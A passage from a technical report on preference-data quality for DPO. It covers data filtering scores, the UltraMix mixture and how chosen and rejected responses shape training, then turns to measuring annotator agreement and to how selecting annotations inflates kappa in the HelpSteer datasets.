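A low ratio means the prompt makes the response much easier to predict. A ratio near 1 means the prompt hardly helps, and a ratio above 1 suggests the response doesn't fit the prompt. Researchers devised IFD to choose examples for a model to imitate. They keep examples whose ratios are high but still below 1, on the theory that the model has more to learn from them.

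A useless response can get a high IFD score because the prompt does little to help predict it. Suppose the answer "ten minutes from when the water boils" has a loss of 3.0 on its own and 1.5 after a question about boiling eggs, which gives a ratio of 0.5. A stock reply asking the user to rephrase might have a loss of 1.00 on its own and 0.98 after the question. Its ratio of 0.98 would make it look more valuable than the real answer. IFD can help to find unusual responses, but judging their quality requires another score.

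Prompt quality ratings measure how clear, specific and well structured a request is. They are a poor guide to response quality when a model can work around a badly written prompt. Djuhera and colleagues found that many coding prompts graded "very poor" had contradictory requirements or missing information, yet the responses contained working programs because the models made reasonable assumptions. *AIR* (He and colleagues, 2025) instead generates responses with several models, scores them and calculates how much the scores vary. This tests the prompt on actual models, but takes far more computing than grading the prompt itself.

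A similarity score measures how much two responses differ, and so how much a label can distinguish, but not whether either response is good. The score can be high even when the responses differ in the one detail that matters.

### Five datasets compared

Djuhera and colleagues applied several of these scores to five open datasets. Three of them, TuluDPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 (which they call HelpSteer), appear earlier in this report. The fourth, ORPO, is a mixture of 44,218 pairs from other open sources. The fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, has about 55,000 pairs, each containing a working program and a version with deliberately inserted bugs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded each prompt's quality and difficulty and classified it by task type. FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored both responses.

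In four of the datasets, more than 75% of the prompts were graded "good" or "excellent". HelpSteer was the exception, with 35% graded "average" or worse, often because the user's request lacked context. HelpSteer also had the smallest score differences between responses, many of them close to zero, so a model may learn less from its pairs.

FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, where an inserted bug often makes one response clearly worse. A disagreement may mean a wrong label, a near-tie or a mistake by the reward model, and these percentages don't separate the three. Djuhera and colleagues call FsfairX independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback, some of whose prompts are also in TuluDPO. A reward model trained on entirely separate data might therefore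 disagree with the labels more often. Djuhera and colleagues also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with another reward model, Skywork. The score differences had a similar overall distribution, but the rejected response scored much higher than the chosen one in more of the pairs.

Chosen responses to better prompts scored higher, which Djuhera and colleagues interpret as evidence that poor instructions weaken preference training. However, rejected responses to better prompts also scored higher, so FsfairX may simply give higher scores to any reasonable response to a detailed question.

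They then used the scores to build a new dataset, UltraMix:

1. Keep pairs whose prompt is "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy", and whose chosen response has the higher reward model score.
2. Within each dataset, drop the quarter of the remaining pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. For Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth, so that code doesn't dominate.
3. Remove duplicate prompts. This left about 170,000 pairs.
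4. Add back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs in which the chosen response has the higher score.
5. Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring chosen responses, even if the prompt is only "average".

The final version has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, which was the best of the five original datasets. The table gives the average score over 14 benchmarks after DPO on each dataset, for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models as before.

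| Training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO, only pairs where the reward model agrees with the label | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |
| UltraMix without the check for reward model agreement | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| Prompt quality filter only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Reward model agreement only | 51.7 | 57.8 |

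The last three rows are variants of UltraMix with some of the filters removed, and all of them did worse than TuluDPO. Checking for agreement was enough to improve TuluDPO on its own, but not to make a good mixture of the five datasets. This may be because the filter removes relatively few coding pairs, so code makes up too large a share of what remains. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the filters work only in combination.

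UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Across all eight models, the average improved by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Training the Llama model took 8 GPU hours instead of 11.

The improvement is partly tailored to the benchmarks. The 170,000-pair version did worse than TuluDPO at coding and following instructions, so Djuhera and colleagues changed the mixture to address those weaknesses and tested it again on the same benchmarks. The gains on six other models show that the recipe isn't specific to Llama and Qwen, but those models were also tested on the same 14 benchmarks. Gains on new benchmarks would be better evidence that the data is better in general.

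It is also unclear how much the last 3,000 pairs contributed. Djuhera and colleagues credit them with raising Llama's score from 55.4 to 56.0. But according to the published composition of the two versions, the number of TuluDPO pairs rose by about 12,000 in this step and the number of UltraFeedback pairs fell by about 9,000, so the better score could have come from the other replacements. The final UltraMix draws 81% of its pairs from TuluDPO, which makes it closer to a pruned TuluDPO than to an even blend of five sources.

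### Why the chosen response should matter most

UltraMix changed the prompts, responses and mix of tasks at once, so it can't show which kind of quality matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies the responses separately, starting with a mathematical analysis.

For a given prompt, let π_c(*y*) be the probability that response *y* appears as a chosen response in the dataset, and π_r(*y*) the probability that it appears as a rejected one. Pan and colleagues assume that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from these two distributions. Now take two responses, *a* and *b*, one of which was chosen and the other rejected. The probability that *a* was the chosen one is:

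$$\frac{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)}{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)+\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_c(b)}{\pi_r(b)}\right)$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with log(π_c/π_r) as the score of a response. DPO fits its own score, β log(π_θ/π_ref), to the same comparisons. At the optimum the two scores are equal apart from a constant, which gives the model that DPO is aiming for:

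$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO therefore raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than the rejected. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, π_r and π_ref cancel and the trained model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the model can become.

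In this analysis, the rejected responses have less influence than the chosen ones. If the chosen responses are almost never rude or garbled, the ratio π_c/π_r is close to zero for both faults, regardless of which is more common among the rejected responses, and the trained model avoids both. The rejected responses must still differ from the chosen ones, because the model would learn nothing if the ratio were 1 everywhere.

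β is usually well below 1 (Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as typical), which loosens the limit set by the chosen responses. Suppose good answers make up 20% of the starting model's output, 20% of the rejected responses and 40% of the chosen ones. With β at 1, the formula gives a model that answers well 40% of the time, the same as the chosen responses. With β at 0.5 it answers well 64% of the time, and with β at 0.1, over 99%. The formula therefore allows a model to become better than the chosen responses, though training normally stops long before it reaches this optimum.

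Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO, as they model it, doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the dataset. This isn't strictly true of real networks, where training on one response also affects similar ones. But the result suggests that good labels can't make up for a dataset in which no response shows the desired behaviour.

### Testing response quality and margin

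Pan and colleagues tested these predictions by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they used a reward model to rank five responses as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied which response was chosen and which was rejected.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge assesses answers to open-ended requests, and the scores are adjusted for length. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

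| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. Mathematics scores changed little in either case, so these results apply mainly to open-ended conversation. A reward model ranked the responses and an AI judge scored the answers, so some of the gain could come from preferences the two share.

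A smaller experiment with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a dataset of volunteer-written conversations, gave a similar result on AlpacaEval 2. Scores rose from 15.2 to 20.9 as the chosen responses improved, and stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 when only the rejected ones changed. But DPO on every version of this dataset, even those with the best chosen responses, made the model worse at following precise instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests this skill, fell from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7.

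Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the margin between their scores. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built datasets with different combinations of quality and margin. At a margin of about 3.5, raising the average score of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the AlpacaEval 2 result from 24.3 to 33.0. At a margin of about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 increased the result from 21.3 to 28.4.

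Changing only the margin had much less effect. In the cleanest comparisons, which kept the same chosen responses, widening the margin from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the result from 31.6 to 33.0, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised another result from 28.4 to 29.2. In the comparisons of quality, the rejected responses had to improve along with the chosen ones to keep the margin constant, so the gain can't be attributed to the chosen responses alone.

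Consistent with that result, *AIR* found that pairs in which both responses scored highly trained better models than low-scoring pairs with the same margin. Moderate margins worked best, which is plausible because a very small margin gives the model little to learn and a very large one may only teach it to avoid obvious mistakes.

Other studies disagree about margins. Pan and colleagues cite two that found larger margins better and two that favoured moderate ones. Djuhera and colleagues tested the question on HelpSteer3-Preference by keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward margins. This lowered the average benchmark score by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Keeping every pair in which the chosen response scored higher, by any margin, raised the averages by 0.7 and 0.4 points. Part of the loss from the stricter filter could be due to having less data, but a large margin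 alone is still a poor reason to keep a pair.

Djuhera and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their mixture of five datasets, but the results are doubtful. The reported scores for the version that combines a large-gap filter with their prompt quality filter are identical to those for the 170,000-pair UltraMix on all 14 benchmarks, for both Llama and Qwen. Two different datasets would almost never produce such a match, so the numbers may have been copied by mistake.

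Where the rejected responses come from can matter more than their scores. When Pan and colleagues had the model in training write the rejected responses for 10% of the data, its AlpacaEval 2 result rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-scoring chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with low-scoring ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. But the model trained with high-scoring chosen responses did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where its score fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

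If the model being trained writes all the rejected responses and the chosen ones stay fixed, DPO becomes almost the same as imitating the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues derived this for small values of β and confirmed it by experiment. With UltraFeedback data, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and plain imitation scored 35.8. With Open Assistant 2 data, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. In this setting, a developer who has excellent chosen responses gains little from collecting rejected ones.

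### Learning from two weak responses

Weak chosen responses can also be useful. In the experiment with ranked responses, training on the low and worst responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes training 8-billion-parameter models on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and an even smaller model wrote the rejected one. The results matched those of Tulu 3, whose comparisons relied on much stronger models, including GPT-4o. Comparisons between weak responses could improve a model even when training it to imitate those responses made it worse. This is because a model can learn better behaviour from the difference between two responses, even if neither is as good as what it can already write.

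This conflicts with the idea that a model can't become better than the chosen responses, but not with the formula for DPO, which allows the model to surpass them when β is small. It is also consistent with the finding that better chosen responses help, since weak pairs can be useful even if strong pairs are more useful. Weak pairs need a consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses, in the right direction. The harmlessness data often lacks this, because learning to prefer confusion to harmful advice doesn't teach a model to refuse clearly.

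Text quality also matters more for some training methods than for others. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that mixing low-quality texts into the data harmed DPO but not training with a separate reward model. The language model in those experiments had only 160 million parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models. But the difference makes sense, since only DPO trains the language model on the dataset's own responses. A developer might therefore remove the detective pair from a DPO dataset but keep it for training a reward model, which also has to rank bad responses correctly.

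## Measuring agreement between human annotators

Labels can be unreliable even when the responses are good. The usual way to check them is to have several people judge the same pairs of responses and count how often they agree. A high agreement rate can be misleading, because annotators can make the same mistake and dataset builders sometimes discard dissenting judgments before calculating the rate.

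### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Guessing produces agreement too: two people who choose between two responses by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, and *p_e* is the expected agreement, which the annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random while keeping their overall rate for each label. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs and each picks the first response half the time. Then *p_e* is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.23/0.5 = 0.46.

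Labels with similar percent agreement can have very different kappas. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared messages that AI agents had drafted for a user and marked whether each message leaked private information or omitted something relevant. They agreed on 78.4% of the leak labels and 75.8% of the omission labels, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. The omission kappa is low because annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time.

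Tamber and colleagues say that this base rate deflates kappa, but the low value also points to weak agreement about omissions. If all annotators marked omissions at about the same rate, the figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second marked the same response only about 27% of the time. Most of the agreement comes from responses that neither marked. Annotators also hadn't seen the documents the agent had read, so they noticed a missing fact mainly when the other response included it.

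Kappa can also be uninformative when one label is rare. *ragR* (2026) reports a test in which two annotators disagreed on only one of 30 statements, yet kappa was 0. One annotator had judged every statement to be supported, which makes observed and expected agreement equal whatever the other annotator does. It therefore helps to look at percent agreement, kappa and the share of each label together.

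On an ordered scale, some disagreements are worse than others. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

*O_ij* is the share of items to which one annotator gave *i* and the other gave *j*, and *E_ij* is the share expected by chance. On a scale from −3 to 3, answers of −3 and 3 incur a penalty of 36, while answers of 2 and 3 incur a penalty of 1. This penalty is not fully suited to preferences, because it is the same for answers of −1 and 1 as for answers of 1 and 3. Annotators who answer −1 and 1 disagree about which response is better, while those who answer 1 and 3 differ only about the margin. Since the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only the winner, a developer should also check how often annotators chose the same side.

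Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among three or more annotators. It takes the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item, averages it over all items, and corrects for chance using the overall share of each label. Before this correction, an item with a two-to-one vote scores one third, because only one of the three annotator pairs agrees. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected *disagreement*, and works with missing labels and several kinds of scale.

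| Statistic | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any set of categories, alongside a statistic that corrects for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators who labelled the same items |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two annotators and an ordered scale |
| Fleiss's kappa | The same number of labels for every item, from any members of a pool, with unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Varying numbers of labels per item, with ordered or unordered categories |

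For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues chose weighted Cohen's kappa over Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha because their roughly 1,000 annotators rarely labeled the same set of items. That is a weak reason, since neither of the rejected measures requires the same people to label every item. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study in which people rated how similar two responses were, used the ordinal version of alpha because each annotator had seen only some of the items.

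### From agreement to error

It is tempting to conclude from 73% agreement that 27% of the labels are wrong. But when two annotators disagree about a two-way choice, one of them is right. Suppose that one response really is better and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability *e*. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *a* is:

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2 \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

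With 73% agreement, each annotator is wrong about 16% of the time (*e* ≈ 0.16). A majority vote of three annotators is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which has probability 3*e*²(1−*e*) + *e*³, or about 7%. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of agreement, assuming that each response wins half the time.

| Agreement | Kappa | Error of one annotator | Error of a majority of three |
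|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 28% | 19% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 16% | 7% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 11% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 5% | 1% |

Adding annotators improves the majority label but doesn't raise the agreement between individuals. For this reason, *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, also reports how reliable the combined labels are. It repeatedly splits the annotations at random into two halves and measures how often both halves give the same label. In the example with 73% agreement, the majority labels from two separate groups of three annotators would match 87% of the time.

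A model's accuracy can also be higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, with 71.4% agreement between pairs of experts and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.428. The paper nevertheless calls 71.4% "a practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, had closed most of the gap.

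Under the assumptions above, though, each expert would be wrong 17% of the time. A model that always picked the better report would match a single expert's label 83% of the time and the majority label 92% of the time. The bound fails even if there is no right answer. If 70% of experts prefer one report, two experts chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that picks the more popular report matches a single expert's choice 70% of the time.

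Converting agreement to error assumes that every pair has a single right answer. Two annotators who want different things can disagree without either making a mistake, in which case *e* measures something other than error.

It also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose that on 10% of pairs every annotator chooses the wrong response, perhaps because it contains a link that looks impressive but is dead. Those pairs raise the agreement rate. If overall agreement is still 73%, the majority vote of three annotators is wrong on 18% of pairs, rather than the 7% expected if mistakes were independent, and adding annotators can't bring the error below 10%.

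Differences in difficulty between pairs can also hide errors. If 46% of pairs are obvious and annotators can only guess on the other 54%, they again agree 73% of the time, but each annotator is wrong on 27% of pairs. Taking a majority vote doesn't lower this error rate, because the votes on the hard pairs are random. For equally reliable annotators, the 16% error rate from the formula is a best case.

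### How the HelpSteer datasets selected their annotations

HelpSteer2 is a useful example because Wang and colleagues reported agreement at several stages. They hired annotators in the United States through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and the process had five main steps:

1. Three annotators rated both responses to a prompt, one after the other, which helped them keep the two scores consistent.
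2. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated the responses. The average of 3.41 annotators per sample suggests that this happened about a fifth of the time.
3. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed most.
4. At least two people at Scale AI reviewed each annotation. The company also removed the work of annotators whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others.
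5. Wang and colleagues dropped both responses to a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either one still differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the samples.

By the end, Wang and colleagues had discarded about half of all the annotations. The weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after the first four steps and 0.791 after the last. Some of the first increase may be a real improvement, because they also clarified the guidelines during that stage, for instance on whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. But they discarded annotations in the same stage, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

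Removing annotators who often disagree with others filters out careless ones, but it can also remove a careful annotator who notices errors that the rest miss.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. Three to five people compared each pair and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web to check facts but were not allowed to use language models. Wang and colleagues again kept the three answers that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three were still more than two points apart.

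### How selection inflates agreement

Keeping only the most similar answers raises measured agreement even if the annotators are guessing. With two possible labels, five random votes always include three that match, so keeping those three for every pair gives 100% agreement and a kappa of 1.

On the longer HelpSteer scale, keeping only the three most similar answers can also change the label. If five annotators answered −3, −1, 1, 2 and 3, two would prefer the first response and three the second, and the average would be 0.4, close to a tie. The three most similar answers, 1, 2 and 3, span only two points, so the pair would stay in the dataset with a label of 2, meaning that the second response is "better". The final data would leave out the answers of the two annotators who preferred the first response, one of whom thought it much better.

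HelpSteer2-Preference provides the clearest measurement of how selecting annotations affects agreement, reporting weighted kappa for one set of annotations before and after selection. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. Keeping the three most similar answers and dropping pairs with a spread of more than two points raised it to 0.843, and removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The paper describes this as evidence that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement, but agreement is bound to rise because the procedure removes disagreement directly.

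Selection can still make the labels more reliable. With two-way labels, keeping three matching votes out of five gives the same label as a majority vote of all five, which is more reliable than a single vote. Dropping disputed pairs can help even more. If annotators err independently 16% of the time, keeping only the pairs on which three annotators all agree would cut the label error from 7% under a three-way majority vote to under 1%, but would discard about 40% of the pairs. Kappa computed after selection can't confirm these gains, because it would be high whether or not the labels had improved.

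### Comparing the published figures

The table lists weighted kappas for several preference datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated the figures for MultiPref and for HelpSteer2 with all annotations included.

| Dataset | What the kappa compares | Annotations included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Preferences, with ties allowed | All four per pair | 0.268 |
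| HelpSteer2 | Differences between two helpfulness scores | All | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness scores of single responses | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness scores of single responses | After clearer guidelines and selection | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Preferences, without ties | All | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Preferences, without ties | After selection | 0.843 |
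| HelpSteer2-Preference | Preferences, without ties | After selection, zero averages removed | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Preferences, without ties | After selection | 0.890 |

The two highest figures measure agreement among only the annotations that were kept. The values from 0.268 to 0.489 are better guides to how far people agree when they judge responses, although they don't all measure the same thing. The 0.389 for HelpSteer2 measures agreement on preferences that Zhang and colleagues derived by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's. A difference contains the noise in both scores, so it can be less consistent than either score alone. MultiPref used different prompts and responses, and mixed crowdworkers with more qualified annotators. Its lower kappa may reflect response pairs that were closer in quality or differences between the two groups of annotators,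 as well as less careful work.

Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference alongside 0.878 for the older dataset, but the two figures are not directly comparable. They say that their analysis of HelpSteer3-Preference includes pairs with a zero average, whereas the 0.878 excludes them. With those pairs included, the older dataset's figure is 0.843, so the newer dataset's advantage is larger than it appears. The improvement could come from better annotators or from pairs with clearer differences.

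Weighted kappa depends on how widely the answers are spread. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the multilingual pairs have the lowest kappa, 0.857, compared with 0.896 for the general pairs. Their preferences are also less spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.70 instead of 2.04. A rough calculation from these figures, using distances on the −3 to 3 scale, gives an average squared disagreement of about 0.9 in both groups. The multilingual annotators probably disagreed about as much as the others, and their kappa is lower because they used strong answers less often.

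None of the weighted kappas in the table can be used in the formula for error rates, which requires the rate at which independent annotators choose the same side. Substituting 0.890 for 2*a* − 1 would give an error rate below 3%, but that estimate would be meaningless because the scale has more than two options and the dissenting answers are missing.

### Checks on individual annotators

Agreement between people is only one kind of reliability. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Krippendorff's distinction between reproducibility (different people give the same answer), stability (one person gives the same answer again later) and accuracy (the answer matches a known standard).

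Having annotators judge the same items twice tests the stability of their judgments, which is especially useful when nobody else can judge for them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

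With so few comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, but the overall rate is low enough to matter. If people had a stable preference and sometimes misreported it at random, 68% consistency would mean they misreported it about 20% of the time. This estimate ignores the option of calling the answers about the same, which counted as a change of mind. The researchers responded by testing their models only on pairs with a "much better" label.

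Annotators who rate consistently can still disagree with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* repeated some pairs after a long delay with the responses in reverse order, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Yet the average correlation between different annotators' ratings of overall similarity was only 0.467. Random carelessness would have made annotators less consistent with themselves as well as with each other, so they probably applied different standards.

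Reversing the order of the responses also helps to detect a preference for one position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether stronger models had written more of the second responses or whether annotators favoured the response they read last. Showing some pairs in both orders would distinguish between these explanations.

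Known-answer items test accuracy. For *Play Favorites* (2025), researchers wrote responses that deserved low ratings on a particular quality, including one that said the Normans "were only known for exporting racing donkeys". They removed annotators who repeatedly failed these checks and had others redo their work. Average accuracy on the checks was over 97% in the final data, but this figure was also calculated after selection.

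Including an absurd answer in a comparison mostly tests whether annotators are paying attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) compared two kinds of check in a preference task with 90 annotators. Half received "instructed" questions, which typically tell people what to answer, and half received real comparisons with known answers. In both groups, people who got all the checks right were more accurate on the other items, and the real comparisons separated good annotators from poor ones more clearly. Each person's accuracy is a rough estimate because there were only seven other items. Real comparisons also work as checks only when they have a clear answer, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preferences often have no true answer.

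### Written reasons and undisclosed AI use

A written reason gives reviewers something to check when there is no known answer. The PrivacyAlign interface required an explanation of at least 12 words for each preference, and warned annotators if they tried to save an item after less than 90 seconds or if their answers seemed to contradict each other. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then scored every explanation from 1 to 5 and checked whether it supported the chosen response and whether the details it mentioned appeared in the texts. Tamber and colleagues manually reviewed annotators with many flagged explanations, and removed all the work of those whose poor quality they confirmed.

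For the final preferences, annotators agreed 78.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.606. These figures probably overstate how well people would agree on ordinary pairs. The dataset includes only pairs for which most of the AI judges had agreed on a winner. Tamber and colleagues also had annotators give a first answer, then let them revise it after reading an AI-written list of the information in each response. The list contained no verdict, but it may have drawn annotators' attention to the same details.

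An audit of explanations can catch annotators who write nonsense or reuse the same sentence. It is much less likely to catch someone who asks a chatbot for both the choice and the reason, since chatbots are good at writing specific, consistent explanations. A ban on language models, like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, is hard to enforce if reviewers can't tell whether a chatbot wrote an explanation.

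Undisclosed AI use is hard to detect from agreement because it can raise agreement. Suppose half of the annotators in the earlier example secretly use the same chatbot, which always gives the same answer to a given question and is wrong as often as a person. Any two annotators who use it will always agree. Overall agreement would rise from 73% to about 80%, and kappa from 0.46 to 0.60, but the labels would be no more accurate. The dataset would also contain the chatbot's preferences labeled as human feedback.

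### What papers report

Many papers don't give readers enough information to judge these risks. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model's answers matched a human-checked sample about as well as two people's answers matched each other. The papers mentioned training annotators for only 18.7% of tasks.

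Papers gave no agreement statistic for 1,103 of the 1,901 annotation tasks from 2022 to 2025 (58%), though some of these tasks had only one annotator and so no agreement to measure. Papers reported filtering annotations after collection for 23.9% of tasks and described no method of resolving disagreements for 75.6%. The filtering figure is uncertain because even the human readers agreed poorly on whether a paper reported filtering (alpha = 0.194). The survey covers all kinds of annotation, of which preference judgments are a small part, and researchers may have done checks that they didn't report.

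A missing or inflated agreement statistic matters less when a dataset includes every annotator's answers, because anyone can calculate the agreement. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref originally came with only the combined labels, but Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations with the help of the datasets' creators.

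## Separating mistakes from differences of opinion

Individual annotations show who disagreed, but not why. Suppose five annotators compare the two answers to the question about boiling an egg, and three choose the short one and two the long one. The two may have made a mistake, perhaps by overlooking that the long answer leaves out when to start timing. They may want something else from an answer, such as an explanation of how eggs set. Or some of the five may have had no clear preference and chosen only because the task required it.

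A 3–2 vote among annotators can result from a mistake, a difference of opinion, or choices made without a preference. A developer would want to correct a mistake, but would have to decide whose wishes to follow if people want different things. Choices made without a preference deserve little weight. Telling these cases apart takes evidence other than the vote count.

| Check | Someone made a mistake | People want different things | No settled preference |
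|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person again later | Answer often changes | Answer stays the same | Answer often changes |
| Point out the missed fact or instruction | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Answer may go either way |
| Reword the task or swap the responses | Little effect | Little effect | Answer often changes |

These are only tendencies. An annotator who misunderstood the guidelines will repeat the mistake, and a retest alone can't show whether an annotator who changed their answer had slipped or had no preference. Either could explain the 68% consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

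Asking annotators to explain their labels can help separate mistakes from differences of opinion. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, explained their labels, and later reviewed their own and each other's explanations. If an annotator rejects their own earlier explanation, that is good evidence of a mistake. In the review, apparent differences of interpretation often turned out to involve errors.

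People can explain choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then justify each choice on a new page. In 200 trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate". Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences during the task. However, participants could no longer see the two responses side by side, and some justifications still matched their original choice. The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on people's explanations than against relying on their choices.

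The type of task also matters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest running a pilot to check whether clearer instructions remove the disagreement. They should when people are counting names in a document, but some disagreement will remain when people are judging whether language is sexist. Stricter definitions can hide that disagreement without resolving it. They describe a study of television violence whose detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series.

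### Why annotators disagreed in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, where four people compared each pair, 39% of pairs were diverging. For HelpSteer2, they used the difference between an annotator's two helpfulness scores, counting one point as a slight preference and more than one as a significant preference. They found that 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging, including disputed pairs that the published dataset left out.

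The researchers grouped the causes of divergence into ten categories, based on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. To test the categories, three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The table gives the share of diverging pairs in each category. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
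|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
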